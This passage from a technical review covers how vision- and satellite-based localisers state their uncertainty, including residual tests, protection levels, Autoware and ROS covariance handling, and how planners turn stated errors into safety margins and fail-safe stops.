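
1. Solve for the aircraft pose that best fits the four keypoints, weighting each by its stated covariance.
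2. Reproject the corners, which means calculating where they would appear in the image from that pose.
3. Subtract the reprojected corners from the network's keypoints.
4. Whiten the differences, which means dividing them by the stated standard deviations, so that pixels count in units of expected error.
5. Add up the squares and compare the sum with a threshold.

If $u_k$ is keypoint *k*, $\hat u_k$ its reprojection and $\Sigma_k$ its stated covariance, the sum is

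$$T=\sum_k (u_k-\hat u_k)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(u_k-\hat u_k)$$

When the stated errors are correct and Gaussian and there is no fault, *T* follows a chi-squared distribution. It has 2*n* − *m* degrees of freedom, because the *n* keypoints have 2*n* coordinates and the fit estimates *m* pose parameters from them. With four corners and a six-parameter pose, there are two degrees of freedom, so under these conditions *T* averages 2 and exceeds 23.0 in one image in 100,000. In effect, the test checks whether the four points could be the image of a rectangle with the runway's ratio of length to width.

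The algorithm in the 2025 paper appears to reverse the decision. It calculates the chi-squared probability density at *T* and rejects the image if the density is high. With two degrees of freedom, the density is highest at zero, so this rule would reject the most consistent images and accept the least consistent ones. The paper's text and a 2026 paper by several of the same researchers both give the correct rule, which is to reject the image when *T* is above the threshold.

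### Results of the 2025 runway study

The study used 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images from LARD, a public collection of runway approaches. The network's last stage produces a heatmap for each corner and takes the average position, weighted by the heatmap. Valentin and colleagues compared this with a more common design, in which fully connected layers output the coordinates directly. The table gives the mean error in pixels for three standard networks:

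| Network | Fully connected output | Heatmap average |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 | 0.65 |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 | 0.50 |

All the networks processed 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop. The remaining tests used ResNet18 with the heatmap average, which typically predicted a standard deviation of about 1 pixel. These values were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues estimate that raising them by about 20% would calibrate them on the validation images.

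Even this small overconfidence matters for the residual test. If the true standard deviations are 1.2 times the stated ones, *T* is 1.44 times too large, and it exceeds 23.0 in one image in 3,000 instead of one in 100,000. At 30 images per second, and with independent errors, the test would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds instead of about once an hour.

Underconfidence has the opposite effect, because larger stated errors make *T* smaller and more faults pass. Valentin and colleagues describe this correctly, but then recommend slight underconfidence because it supposedly keeps the test sensitive to faults. A better argument for slight underconfidence is that the protection level grows with the stated errors, so it can still cover the larger faults that pass.

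Valentin and colleagues tested fault detection using a mistake the network had actually made, placing the far end of a runway 184 m too close. No aircraft pose fits both the correct near corners and the misplaced far ones, so the reprojected corners miss the keypoints by many standard deviations. When they introduced the same displacement in all the validation images, the resulting values of *T* were clearly separate from the normal ones. They tested only this one kind and size of fault, and a smaller displacement would be harder to detect. They give no detection rate.

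They also appear to have split the images randomly between training and validation, so the same runway could be in both sets. They say the system still needs validation on real-world images.

### Deriving the protection level

A fault can pass the residual test because it is small, or because a wrong pose explains most of it. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how large the pose error could then be. They use the same linear approximation as for the PnP covariance. After whitening, the model is

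$$z=G\delta+v+f$$

where *z* contains the keypoint differences, δ is the pose error to be found, *G* describes how the keypoints move when the pose changes, *v* is noise with a variance of 1, and *f* is the fault. The least-squares estimate of δ is $G^+z$, with $G^+=(G^\top G)^{-1}G^\top$. The fault therefore shifts the pose by $G^+f$, and the differences left after fitting the pose are

$$r=(I-GG^+)(v+f)$$

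The sum *T* is the squared length of *r*. A fault of any size adds nothing to *r* if it moves the keypoints exactly as a change of pose would. The bound would therefore be infinite if all the keypoints could be faulty in any way.

To avoid this, the method considers a list of fault hypotheses. Each one specifies a set *S* of faulty keypoints and assumes that the others are correct. The correct ones must be enough to determine the pose, so at most *n* − *m*/2 keypoints can be faulty. With four corners and a full pose, this allows only one. If each keypoint has an independent fault probability *p*, the probability of a hypothesis with |*S*| faulty keypoints is

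$$P(S)=p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-|S|}$$

The next step is to find the worst direction for the fault. Write *f* = *Ad*, where *d* contains the whitened shifts of the faulty keypoints and *A* puts them in the right rows. For pose component *j*, the slope is the pose error caused by the fault divided by the residual it leaves:

$$\text{slope}=\frac{|a^\top d|}{\sqrt{d^\top M d}},\qquad a=(G^+A)^\top e_j,\qquad M=A^\top(I-GG^+)A$$

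The vector $e_j$ selects component *j*. Making the fault larger increases the numerator and denominator equally, so only its direction matters. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the slope is greatest when *d* is proportional to $M^{-1}a$, which gives

$$g_{S,j}=\sqrt{a^\top M^{-1}a}$$

The size of the worst fault depends on how often the test may miss one. If the fault alone leaves a residual of length λ, *T* follows a non-central chi-squared distribution, which shifts upward relative to the threshold as λ grows. The method finds the λ at which the test misses the fault as often as the risk budget allows. Larger faults trigger the test more often, and smaller ones shift the pose by less than $g_{S,j}\lambda$.

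Finally, the method adds a margin for ordinary noise, which is *k* times the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ from the pose covariance:

$$\text{PL}_j=\max_S g_{S,j}\,\lambda+k\,\sigma_j$$

In their simulations, Bruvik and colleagues allow an integrity risk and a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵ each, and assume *p* is 10⁻⁴. Half of the integrity risk covers noise without a fault, which makes *k* about 4.57. The other half covers faults. One of the four corners is faulty with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, so the test is allowed to miss up to 1.2% of faults, and λ is about 7.0.

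The same calculation is easier to follow in one dimension. Suppose a car averages measurements of its lateral position from four landmarks, each with an independent error of 0.10 m. The standard deviation of the average is 0.05 m. With the same probabilities as above, λ is about 7.2. A fault of 0.83 m on one landmark leaves a residual of this size and shifts the average by a quarter of the fault, or 0.21 m. Adding the noise margin of 4.57 × 0.05 = 0.23 m gives a protection level of 0.44 m. A bound for noise alone would be 0.22 m. Protecting against a single fault therefore doubles the bound, but the result is still within the 0.57 m limit for freeways.

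### Results for a simulated runway

Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with an error of 1 pixel in a 4,000 × 3,000 image. With the runway's four corners, the along-track protection level exceeds 700 m when the aircraft is 2 km away, because distance is hard to estimate from the corners when the aircraft faces the runway. The protection levels across the runway and in height are 24–52 m. For orientation, they are below 0.5° for pitch but above 4° for roll and yaw.

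If another instrument supplies the orientation, the bounds at 2 km fall to less than 140 m along the track, about 2.5 m across the runway and about 6 m in height. The height bound is then close to the 5 m vertical alert limit for fully automatic landing. These figures treat the supplied orientation as exact. A heading error of 0.05° would shift the estimated position across the runway by about 2 m at that distance, which is most of the 2.5 m bound.

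More keypoints help even when the orientation is unknown. At a distance of 1 km, the along-track bound changes as follows:

| Keypoints along the runway edges | Along-track protection level |
|---|---|
| 4 | over 400 m |
| 20 | about 32 m |
| 30 | below 26 m |

Averaging noise over five times as many keypoints would reduce 400 m only to about 180 m. Most of the improvement comes from having enough keypoints to check against one another, since four corners leave only two degrees of freedom for this check. Beyond that, each additional keypoint helps less. For large *n*, the noise margin is proportional to $n^{-1/2}$. The fault term falls faster, as $n^{-3/4}$, because each keypoint's influence on the pose falls as 1/*n* while the size of fault that can pass the test grows only as $n^{1/4}$.

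With at least five keypoints, the method can also cover two simultaneous faults. This makes the bound larger, but the difference shrinks as the number of keypoints grows.

### How far the assumptions hold

Satellite navigation has records of how often satellites fail. Neural networks have no equivalent, so Bruvik and colleagues assumed a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ per keypoint and left its measurement to future work. The 2025 validation set, with 5,044 corners, was too small to confirm this value. Even if none of the corners were faulty, one could only conclude with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 6 × 10⁻⁴, assuming the four corners in each image are independent.

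The fault probability *p* affects whether any bound is possible. With four corners and a full pose, the method cannot protect against two faulty corners, so it subtracts the probability of two faults from the permitted risk. This probability is 6 × 10⁻⁸ if *p* is 10⁻⁴, but if *p* were 1.3 × 10⁻³, it would use up the entire permitted risk of 10⁻⁵.

The assumption that faults are independent is even weaker. When the 2025 network misplaced the far end of the runway, it moved two corners at once. Valentin and colleagues call this a common failure mode, but if faults were independent with *p* = 10⁻⁴, both far corners would be wrong in only one image in 100 million. The four-corner protection level for a full pose does not cover this double fault. The residual test detected it at 184 m, but is not guaranteed to detect other pairs of errors, some of which leave no residual. If the orientation is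 known, two correct corners are enough to determine the position, so the method could cover double faults.

The test can miss an error shared by all the keypoints. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of the same size, and the network marks the corners of the wrong one. The four points fit the expected rectangle, so *T* is small, but the position is wrong by the distance between the runways. The 2025 evaluation could not reveal this mistake because Valentin and colleagues had cropped each image around the correct runway. They acknowledge that the test becomes less effective as the keypoint errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect a fault when the correlation is perfect. Detecting such an error requires an independent source, like a satellite position.

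Both parts of the protection level are proportional to the estimated keypoint errors, so if the network's estimates are half the true pixel errors, the bound is also half of what it should be. The residual test gives some protection, because errors that are consistently larger than estimated cause many alarms, but it gives less if the network is overconfident in only a few images.

The simulated error of 1 pixel is also more favourable than the 2025 result suggests. That system repeatedly halves the image's width and height until the runway fits into 224 × 224 pixels. At 1 km in the simulation, the runway is about 830 pixels tall, so the system would shrink the image at least fourfold. An error of 1 pixel in the small image would then be 4 pixels in the original, and the protection levels would be four times as large.

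The linear approximation also becomes doubtful when the bound is this large. A bound of 700 m at 2 km is more than a third of the distance to the runway, and the keypoints do not move in proportion to the pose over such a range.

### Bounds from a camera and a lidar map

An earlier method for cars does without a list of faults. In *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021), Gupta and Gao of Stanford start from a position estimate, a camera image and a lidar map, and calculate how wrong the position could be:

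1. The system chooses 24 random poses near the estimate, up to 1 m and 5° away on each axis.
2. For each pose, it renders the map as the camera would see it from there. A network compares this view with the real image and estimates the distance to the true position, with a covariance.
3. The system subtracts the known shift between that pose and the original estimate. If the network is reliable, all 24 results now agree on the error of the original estimate.
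4. Each result becomes one Gaussian in a mixture, and results far from the median receive less weight.
5. The protection level is the distance that the mixture gives only a 1% chance of exceeding.

Disagreement between the 24 results therefore widens the bound. This widening reduced the failure rates in the comparison described earlier. In normal operation, the protection level exceeded the true error by an average of 0.49 m laterally, 0.77 m longitudinally and 0.38 m vertically.

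Giving less weight to outliers reduced these gaps by up to 5 cm without raising the failure rate above 1%. But it could be dangerous in a street with repeated façades, where the few results that disagree with the majority may be the correct ones.

The method raised many false alarms, with Gupta and Gao reporting rates of 47% laterally, 40% longitudinally and 14% vertically. Their formula weights false and justified alarms by how often the true error was inside or outside the limit, so these figures are not simply the share of safe positions that caused an alarm.

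When Gupta and Gao tried to reduce the permitted risk below 1%, either the failure rate did not fall accordingly or the bounds and false alarms increased considerably. The mixture therefore did not describe rare errors well. The 24 results also share one image, one map and one network, so an error in any of these can shift all the results. The test would have missed some of these errors because the map and the images came from the same drive. Gupta and Gao also chose the initial position errors at random, so these do not represent the errors of a localiser in operation.

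### Bounds for satellites combined with other sensors

Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *IM-GIV*, applied the slope calculation to a factor graph that combines satellite, inertial and camera measurements. They assumed fault probabilities of 10⁻⁵ for a single satellite, 10⁻³ for the inertial sensor and 10⁻⁴ for the camera. They then added faults, each lasting 20 seconds, to a recording from a sports field. For example, one fault added 15 m to the measured distance from one satellite, and another added 5 pixels to every visual measurement.

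The bound contained the horizontal error in all the cases shown, whether or not the system had removed the faulty measurements. After removal, the average error was about 0.65 m and the average bound was between 2.8 m and 5.5 m, depending on the fault. It always stayed within the alert limit of 6 m. The bounds may be this wide partly because the method adds up the covariances that each type of sensor would give alone, although combining sensors normally reduces uncertainty. The field had an open sky and many visible satellites, so the test does not show how the method would perform between tall buildings.

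*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels*, from October 2026, applies solution separation to two drives in Hong Kong. For each fault hypothesis *m*, the system also computes the position without the suspect satellites. If this differs from the normal position by more than a threshold $T_m$, the system withdraws the protection level. Otherwise, the normal position is within $T_m$ of one that the suspected fault did not affect. The position error is therefore at most $T_m$ plus the error of that other position. For each axis, the protection level PL is the solution of

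$$2Q\!\left(\frac{\text{PL}-b_0}{\sigma_0}\right)+\sum_m p_m\,Q\!\left(\frac{\text{PL}-T_m-b_m}{\sigma_m}\right)=\text{permitted risk}$$

Here *Q*(*x*) is the probability that a Gaussian error is more than *x* standard deviations above its mean, and $p_m$ is the probability of the fault. For the position computed without the suspect satellites, $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation and $b_m$ is an allowance for constant offsets. The subscript 0 refers to the normal position.

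The hypotheses include faults in single satellites, in whole satellite systems such as GPS, and in any two of these together. The horizontal results were:

| | 22 km road drive | 4.5 km drive in a dense urban area |
|---|---|---|
| Valid protection levels | 1,310 | 1,241 |
| Errors above the protection level | 0 | 0 |
| Largest error with a valid protection level | 11.7 m | 56.5 m |
| Average protection level | 12.9 m | 26.0 m |
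| Availability with a 15 m alert limit | 87.7% | 20.8% |

A limit of 15 m may suit some road applications, but it is 26 times the lateral limit for a self-driving car on a freeway. Even with this loose limit, the position was available only about a fifth of the time in the dense area, partly because the system had no position for 15% of the drive.

A protection level can cover an error that the test misses. In one example, the researchers injected a fault by adding 30 m to the measured distance from one satellite and subtracting 30 m from another. The resulting separation reached 97% of its threshold, so the test raised no alarm. The horizontal error was 9.6 m, within the protection level of 14.1 m. Ordinary errors on this route were about 8 m, so this was not a severe test of the bound.

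For comparison, the researchers computed a bound from the stated covariance alone. On the longer drive, the error exceeded this bound once, by 2 cm, which is less than the uncertainty of the reference position. Including faults and constant offsets increased the average bound by 5.5% and left a margin of 0.44 m at that moment.

The absence of failures is weak evidence that the risk is as low as the intended 10⁻⁷. Because the errors changed slowly, each set of results was equivalent to only 9 to 44 independent samples, so the true failure probability could be as high as 7–32%. Confirming 10⁻⁷ would take about 30 million independent samples without a failure, or about 50 years at the longer drive's rate of one horizontal sample every 55 seconds.

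The method also leaves earlier measurements from a suspect satellite in the factor graph, because it removes only the latest ones. If the fault began several seconds ago, it affects both positions, so their separation is smaller than it should be. This would matter for a learned localiser whose mistakes persist from frame to frame. The researchers tested one gradually growing satellite fault and found no error above the protection level, but they note that one test does not establish protection in general.

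## What the planner receives and how it acts on it

The planner software chooses a vehicle's path and speed. It usually does not receive the camera images or the filter's calculations, so it depends on the pose and stated error that the localisation software sends. The planner turns this error into a safety margin. If the margin does not fit within the lane, the vehicle has to get better information, slow down or stop.

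### Forms of stated uncertainty

Many robots exchange data through ROS, the Robot Operating System, an open-source collection of robot software. Its *PoseWithCovariance* message contains a pose and the 36 entries of a six-by-six covariance matrix, whose rows and columns follow the order *x*, *y*, *z*, then the rotations about the three axes. The message has no field for heavy tails, a second possible position or the probability of a fault, so a planner that needs these has to assume them.

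Other forms keep different information:

| Form | What the planner can do with it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance matrix | Calculate a margin in any direction for any probability, if the errors are Gaussian | Heavy tails, separate possible positions, faults |
| Weighted samples | Add up the weights of the poses that would be unsafe | Rare errors, since 1,000 equal samples cannot show a risk below 0.1% |
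| Bounded set | Plan for the worst pose in the set | Which poses in the set are likely |
| Protection level | Compare one number per axis with the alert limit | The typical error, which is usually much smaller |
| Healthy/unhealthy flag | Continue or stop | The size and direction of the error |

Weighted samples suit places that look alike, because a system can put half the weight on each of two identical staircases. ROS's *WeightedPoseWithCovariance* gives each pose a weight between 0 and 1 for this purpose. A system can also send its uncertainty estimate in more than one form. In ROS's *autoware internal localization msgs*, one reply contains a pose, its covariance and a yes/no value for whether the pose is reliable. Docs.rs lists a message library for satellite receivers with separate types for covariances and protection levels.

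The covariance in the message may not describe the current error at all. Autoware, open-source software for self-driving vehicles, normally estimates a vehicle's position by matching laser scans to a map using NDT, a conventional algorithm. The default covariance in Autoware's *ndt scan matcher* is a fixed matrix, with standard deviations of 0.15 m along each axis and 0.025 radians (1.4°) for each rotation. The September 2026 version in ROS Index's *autoware_ndt_scan_matcher package from autoware_core repo* also lists outputs for a covariance estimated during operation by repeating the match from several starting poses.

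### From map axes to lane axes

Autoware's *Localization component design* specifies the pose and its covariance in map coordinates, but a planner needs the error across the lane. If the lane runs at an angle ψ anticlockwise from east, the lateral variance is

$$\sigma_{\text{lat}}^2=\sigma_E^2\sin^2\psi-2\,\sigma_{EN}\sin\psi\cos\psi+\sigma_N^2\cos^2\psi$$

where $\sigma_E^2$ and $\sigma_N^2$ are the east and north variances and $\sigma_{EN}$ is their covariance. In the tunnel that runs north-east, this gives the correct 0.05 m. Without the middle term, it gives 1.41 m, and the planner would refuse to drive. The lane direction must also be right. If the planner uses a direction 5° off, as it might on a bend, some of the 2 m error along the tunnel appears as lateral error and the result is 0.18 m.

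Mistakes in the order of the entries can be more dangerous. Software written to read the rotations first would treat Autoware's default rotation variances as position variances, and take the position error to be 0.025 m instead of 0.15 m. Units can differ even within one system. The navigation filter in PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, estimates position in latitude and longitude but reports the uncertainty in metres north, east and down.

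The stated error also applies to one point on the vehicle. In Autoware, this is the point on the ground below the middle of the rear axle. At a distance *L* ahead of it, the heading error adds to the lateral error:

$$\sigma_{\text{front}}^2=\sigma_{\text{lat}}^2+L^2\sigma_\psi^2+2L\,\sigma_{\text{lat},\psi}$$

The last term is zero if the two errors are uncorrelated. In that case, a lateral error of 0.10 m at the axle and a heading error of 0.025 radians give a lateral error of 0.14 m at a point 4 m further forward.

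### Delay and sudden corrections

A pose is already out of date when it reaches the planner. At 30 m/s, a car travels 3 m in a tenth of a second, so the planner must use the timestamp to move the pose forward. This adds uncertainty, because the speed and heading are uncertain too. If their errors are constant and independent of the position error, then after a delay τ on a straight road,

$$\sigma_{\text{lat}}^2(\tau)=\sigma_{\text{lat}}^2+(v\tau\sigma_\psi)^2,\qquad \sigma_{\text{long}}^2(\tau)=\sigma_{\text{long}}^2+(\tau\sigma_v)^2$$

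With a heading error of 0.5°, a lateral error of 0.10 m barely changes in a tenth of a second but grows to 0.28 m after a full second. Transit delays are usually much shorter than a second, but the planner needs the same formula to predict its uncertainty further along the path. Autoware's design calls for at least 50 poses per second, or one every 0.6 m at this speed.

The estimated position can also jump when the filter receives a correction. A controller that followed the jump would steer sharply even though the car had not moved. To avoid this, a developer in the forum discussion *Localization Architecture* recommends keeping a second coordinate frame based on odometry. Positions in that frame drift but do not jump, so the car can use it to steer smoothly and use the map frame for its route.

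### From a standard deviation to a safety margin

A chance constraint limits the probability that a planned path is unsafe. Suppose the car's side is planned to be a distance *d* from the lane line, and the lateral error *e* is Gaussian with zero mean and standard deviation σ. The car crosses the line if *e* is greater than *d*. For a permitted risk δ, the constraint is

$$P(e>d)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac d\sigma\right)\le\delta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d\ge\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)\,\sigma$$

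where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. For a risk of 0.1% on one side, $\Phi^{-1}(0.999)$ is 3.09, so a standard deviation of 0.10 m requires a margin of 0.31 m. If the true standard deviation is 0.20 m, this margin is only 1.55 standard deviations and the risk is about 6%, sixty times the permitted value.

For a boundary in any direction, let *a* be the unit vector pointing towards it, *b* its position along that direction and $\hat x$ the planned position. The constraint becomes

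$$a^\top\hat x+\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a}\le b$$

The planner can treat an uncertain car as a slightly larger one and use ordinary path-planning methods. Planners that minimise time or distance often choose paths at the edge of the permitted region, so an overconfident covariance is likely to affect the path driven.

In a 3 m street, the largest passenger vehicle has 0.45 m of space on each side. If the localiser understates its standard deviation and the margin is 0.31 m, 0.14 m remains for steering errors. The correct standard deviation of 0.20 m would require a margin of 0.62 m, and no path would satisfy the constraint. An overconfident localiser therefore lets the car enter a street that it should avoid or cross by other means.

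The margin also depends on assumptions about the errors. For the same standard deviation of 0.10 m:

| Assumption | Margin for a risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Gaussian errors, one side, one moment | 0.31 m |
| Gaussian errors, both sides together | 0.33 m |
| Logistic errors, one side | 0.38 m |
| Gaussian errors, one side, 50 positions along a path | 0.41 m |
| Any distribution with zero mean, one side | 3.16 m |

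The figure for 50 positions comes from dividing the risk equally between them, which is safe however their errors are correlated. If the error stays the same along the whole path, 0.31 m is enough for all 50. The last row follows from Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean and the variance. Its margin is nearly as wide as a lane, so a planner that relies on a covariance alone has to assume something about the tails of the error distribution.

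### Choosing routes that improve the position estimate

A planner can also choose a route where the localiser should work well. A Kalman filter's covariance does not depend on the measured values, so the planner can calculate the covariance in advance for each candidate route if it can predict which measurements will be available and how accurate they will be.

Suppose a robot must pass through a gate with 0.5 m of space on each side. Its lateral standard deviation is 0.10 m at the start, and odometry adds 0.001 m² of variance per metre. The direct route is 200 m long and has no landmarks, so the standard deviation at the gate is 0.46 m and the 0.1% margin is 1.42 m. Another route is 260 m long but passes a landmark 10 m before the gate, which gives a position fix accurate to 0.10 m. The standard deviation at the gate is then 0.14 m and the margin is 0.43 m. Only the longer route keeps the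 margin below 0.5 m.

A learned localiser's accuracy is harder to predict because the covariance it outputs depends on an image the robot has not yet taken. The planner could use average errors from earlier drives, but these may not apply in different weather or light.

Choosing the route with the lowest stated error also favours routes where the localiser is overconfident. Suppose ten routes have the same real error, and their stated errors are right on average but vary by 20% from route to route. If this variation is Gaussian, the lowest stated error is about 31% too small on average. A margin calculated for a risk of 0.1% then typically allows a risk of about 1.6%. Stated errors that are calibrated over all routes can therefore be too small on the chosen ones.

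### Controllers that tolerate a bounded error

A bounded set allows a guarantee that does not depend on probabilities. Suppose a car's distance from the lane centre is *y*, its localiser measures *y* + *e*, and the controller removes a fraction *k* of the measured distance at each step. Wind or an uneven road adds a disturbance *w*:

$$y_{t+1}=y_t-k(y_t+e_t)+w_t$$

If |*e*| never exceeds $\bar e$ and |*w*| never exceeds $\bar w$, the distance from the lane centre eventually stays within

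$$\bar y=\bar e+\frac{\bar w}{k}$$

With a maximum measurement error of 0.30 m, a maximum disturbance of 0.005 m per step and *k* = 0.1, the limit is 0.35 m. The planner can then reserve 0.35 m on each side of its path. The limit holds for every sequence of errors within the bounds, however correlated they are.

A stronger correction reduces the effect of disturbances, but no value of *k* removes the 0.30 m, because the controller cannot distinguish a constant measurement error from a real displacement. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 m move the car by only about 0.02 m with the same controller, because successive errors largely cancel out.

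A true maximum for a learned localiser's error is hard to find. A 99% conformal region does not provide one, and the controller's guarantee no longer holds once an error falls outside that region.

### How Autoware responds to a large stated error

Autoware's localisation error monitor checks two values from the covariance: the longest radius of the position's error ellipse, and its size in the vehicle's lateral direction. It multiplies both by 3 and compares them with these defaults:

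| Monitored value | Warning | Error | Standard deviation at the error threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral size | 0.25 m | 0.30 m | 0.10 m |
| Longest radius | 1.2 m | 1.5 m | 0.50 m |

The monitor checks only the stated covariance. In the earlier example of a filter with an overconfident fix, the stated error was 0.098 m and the real error was 0.48 m. Three times the stated value is 0.294 m, so the monitor would issue a warning but not an error. A scan-matching score is also an unreliable substitute. In a forum answer about an older Autoware version, xmfcx (2021) wrote that the score could be good while the estimated pose wandered around the map, and recommended comparing the pose with wheel odometry, inertial data and a vehicle model.

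Autoware's *Diagnostics* describes how an error spreads. Each function depends on others, so an error in localisation also makes the autonomous driving mode unavailable. An error that lasts longer than a set time can remain in force until someone resets it. Autoware's *Fail-safe* then lists three responses:

- A comfortable stop, with gentle braking.
- Pulling over to the side of the road, which is off in the standard launch settings.
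- An emergency stop, with as much braking as possible.

The vehicle can change from either of the gentler responses to an emergency stop, but not back. According to Autoware's *mrm_handler*, the vehicle also makes an emergency stop if the list of available driving modes does not arrive for half a second.

### Slowing, switching sensors and stopping

Slowing down does not correct a position error, but it shortens the distance that the car must cover without a reliable position. Suppose a car loses its position on a straight road and steers by odometry, with a constant heading error of 0.5°:

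| Speed and braking | Stopping distance | Lateral error added |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s, gentle (2.5 m/s²) | 180 m | 1.57 m |
| 30 m/s, hard (6 m/s²) | 75 m | 0.65 m |
| 15 m/s, gentle (2.5 m/s²) | 45 m | 0.39 m |

The largest passenger vehicle has only 0.75 m on each side in a freeway lane, and it would be well outside that lane after a gentle stop from 30 m/s. A car that slows at the first warning therefore has more options if localisation fails later. An ISO standard (2024) sets minimum requirements for a straight stop and an in-lane stop. An in-lane stop needs a way to follow the lane after localisation fails, such as a camera that detects lane lines.

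Switching to another sensor may avoid the stop. An optional Autoware package chooses between a satellite position and the scan matcher based on the standard deviation the satellite receiver reports. Up to 0.10 m, it uses only the satellite position, and above 0.25 m only the scan matcher. In between, it sends both to the filter and lowers the scan matcher's reported error from 0.30 m to 0.15 m as the satellite error rises. This smooths the transition, but it makes the scan matcher's reported error depend on the quality of the satellite signal rather than on the scan matcher's own accuracy. A flowchart in the package's documentation gives the limit for heading error as 0.3 radians, but the parameter's name specifies degrees, which would make the limit 57 times smaller.

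The system can switch only if it notices the fault. PX4's *Using the ECL EKF* explains that choosing a sensor before its data reach a single filter protects against lost data, but not against data too inaccurate for the filter to handle. Overconfidence can also delay the response to lost data. The forum post *Neat experiements with fixed wing loss of GPS* describes a flight in which the operators switched off satellite positioning and the aircraft circled for more than six minutes before the position failsafe started. From this and a few other flights, the author concluded that the filter's stated error was probably too small for that aircraft.

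ArduPilot, another drone autopilot, uses a filter that ignores satellite positions that suddenly disagree with its prediction, according to *EKF Failsafe*. If the disagreement lasts, usually for about seven seconds, the filter resets its position to the satellite one. Allowing a larger disagreement before a reset lets the filter ignore larger satellite errors, but it also lets inertial and compass errors grow further.

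### A robot that checks place recognition before acting

In most tests of localisation uncertainty, no vehicle acts on the result. Claxton, Malone and colleagues tested a yes/no check of location estimates in a navigation task (*Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates*, 2024). A small wheeled robot had to stop within 0.5 m of a goal that was 5, 10, 25 or 50 m away, in an office or on a university campus. It located itself by finding the stored image most similar to its current view.

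A small neural network predicted whether each match was within 0.5 m of the robot's true position indoors, or 1 m outdoors. Its inputs were 192 statistics about the new image, the matched image and the similarity of the new image to all the stored ones. Training penalised accepting a bad match 3 to 35 times as heavily as rejecting a good one, depending on the place-recognition system. The robot ignored rejected matches and stopped as soon as an accepted one placed it at the goal or beyond.

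Claxton and colleagues compared this monitor with a simple limit on image similarity, set strictly enough to match the monitor's precision on training data. Precision is the share of accepted matches that are correct. Each entry gives the share of successful missions, then the mean distance from the goal when the robot reported arrival:

| Place-recognition system | No check | Strict similarity limit | Learned monitor |
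|---|---|---|---|
| AP-GeM | 34.4%, 12.4 m | 16.8%, 6.7 m | 50.9%, 3.3 m |
| NetVLAD | 31.0%, 13.5 m | 24.5%, 5.3 m | 47.1%, 4.7 m |
| SALAD | 59.0%, 3.6 m | 31.6%, 13.2 m | 67.4%, 1.1 m |

A single match that wrongly placed the robot beyond the goal could end a mission too early. The robot took an image every 5 cm, so a 50 m route involved about 1,000 matches. If just one in 1,000 matches had this error, and the errors were independent, 63% of such missions would end too early.

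Rejecting too many matches also made missions fail. The robot took only about 12 images in the part of the route where it could stop successfully, and if it rejected the matches for all of them, it drove past the goal. As a result, fewer missions succeeded with the strict limit than with no check at all. With SALAD as the place-recognition system, a looser limit, which accepted as many correct matches in training as the learned monitor, did slightly better than the monitor, with 69.6% of missions succeeding. A learned check may add little when the place-recognition system is already good.

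In another experiment, the robot chose the best accepted match from the last 1.5 m and used odometry to calculate its current position. With AP-GeM, the monitor reduced the mean error from 2.29 m to 0.32 m, though the largest error was still 33 m. The strict limit reduced the largest error to 1.04 m but retained only about a quarter of the position estimates. It gave the smallest errors here but did worst in the stopping task, so the right strictness depends on how long the robot can continue without a position.

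The robot used a separate lidar position to follow its route, so place recognition determined only when it stopped. The 800 missions per system add up to 18 km, but the recordings covered only about 1.5 km, so many missions must have reused the same images. The monitor also does not give the error in metres, which a planner would need to calculate a margin.

### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm can cause a crash by itself. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), which the self-driving company Pony.ai filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes such a crash in Fremont, California, on 28 October 2021. A diagnostic check compared location values and mistook a tiny rounding difference for a real mismatch. It shut down the automated driving system while the car was moving in driverless mode (NHTSA, 2022). Less than two and a half seconds later, the car hit a street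 sign on the median. Nobody was hurt, and Pony.ai corrected the code that evening. The recall covered the software in three vehicles.

The position was correct, and the harm came from the response to the alarm. A fallback system that kept steering while braking might have avoided the sign.

Replacing the localiser can also cause false alarms if the system's settings stay the same. Autoware's *Localization launch files* warns that the default settings require status messages from the NDT scan matcher. If a developer uses another localiser, the system treats the absence of these messages as an error, and the vehicle cannot enter autonomous mode until the developer changes the settings.

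Whether stopping is safer than continuing depends on the risk of each. Let *p* be the probability that the car is outside its safe limits, *h* the probability of a fatal crash if it is, and *q* the probability that stopping causes one. Stopping is safer if

$$p\,h>q$$

Reid and colleagues assume that *h*, the chance that a localisation failure causes a fatal crash, is one in 100. If an emergency stop on a freeway caused a fatal crash once in 100,000 stops, stopping would be safer than continuing only when *p*, the probability that localisation has failed, was above 0.1%. Slowing down is less dangerous than an emergency stop, so it makes sense at a lower *p*. The comparison works only if *p* is calibrated.

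### Driving networks without an explicit pose

End-to-end driving networks turn camera images directly into a path or steering commands, so the planner may not need a separate pose. To stay in a lane, a car only needs its position relative to the lane, which is often visible in the images. An offset in a stored map then doesn't affect the steering, and the system has no pose covariance to calibrate.

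Other tasks still require a position, such as choosing which exit to take. Saleh and colleagues also list services in which vehicles share their positions, including emergency-braking alerts and driving in close convoys. Uncertainty also remains after the pose is removed. In fog, the network can output a path that is 0.5 m too far to one side, and a planner or safety monitor still needs an estimate of how likely that is. The calibration test would then compare the predicted path with the lane, instead of comparing an estimated pose with a reference.

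## Checking calibration in transport

Road tests of calibration compare a car's position estimates with a more accurate reference, ideally on a route that researchers drive many times in different conditions.

### How a road test works

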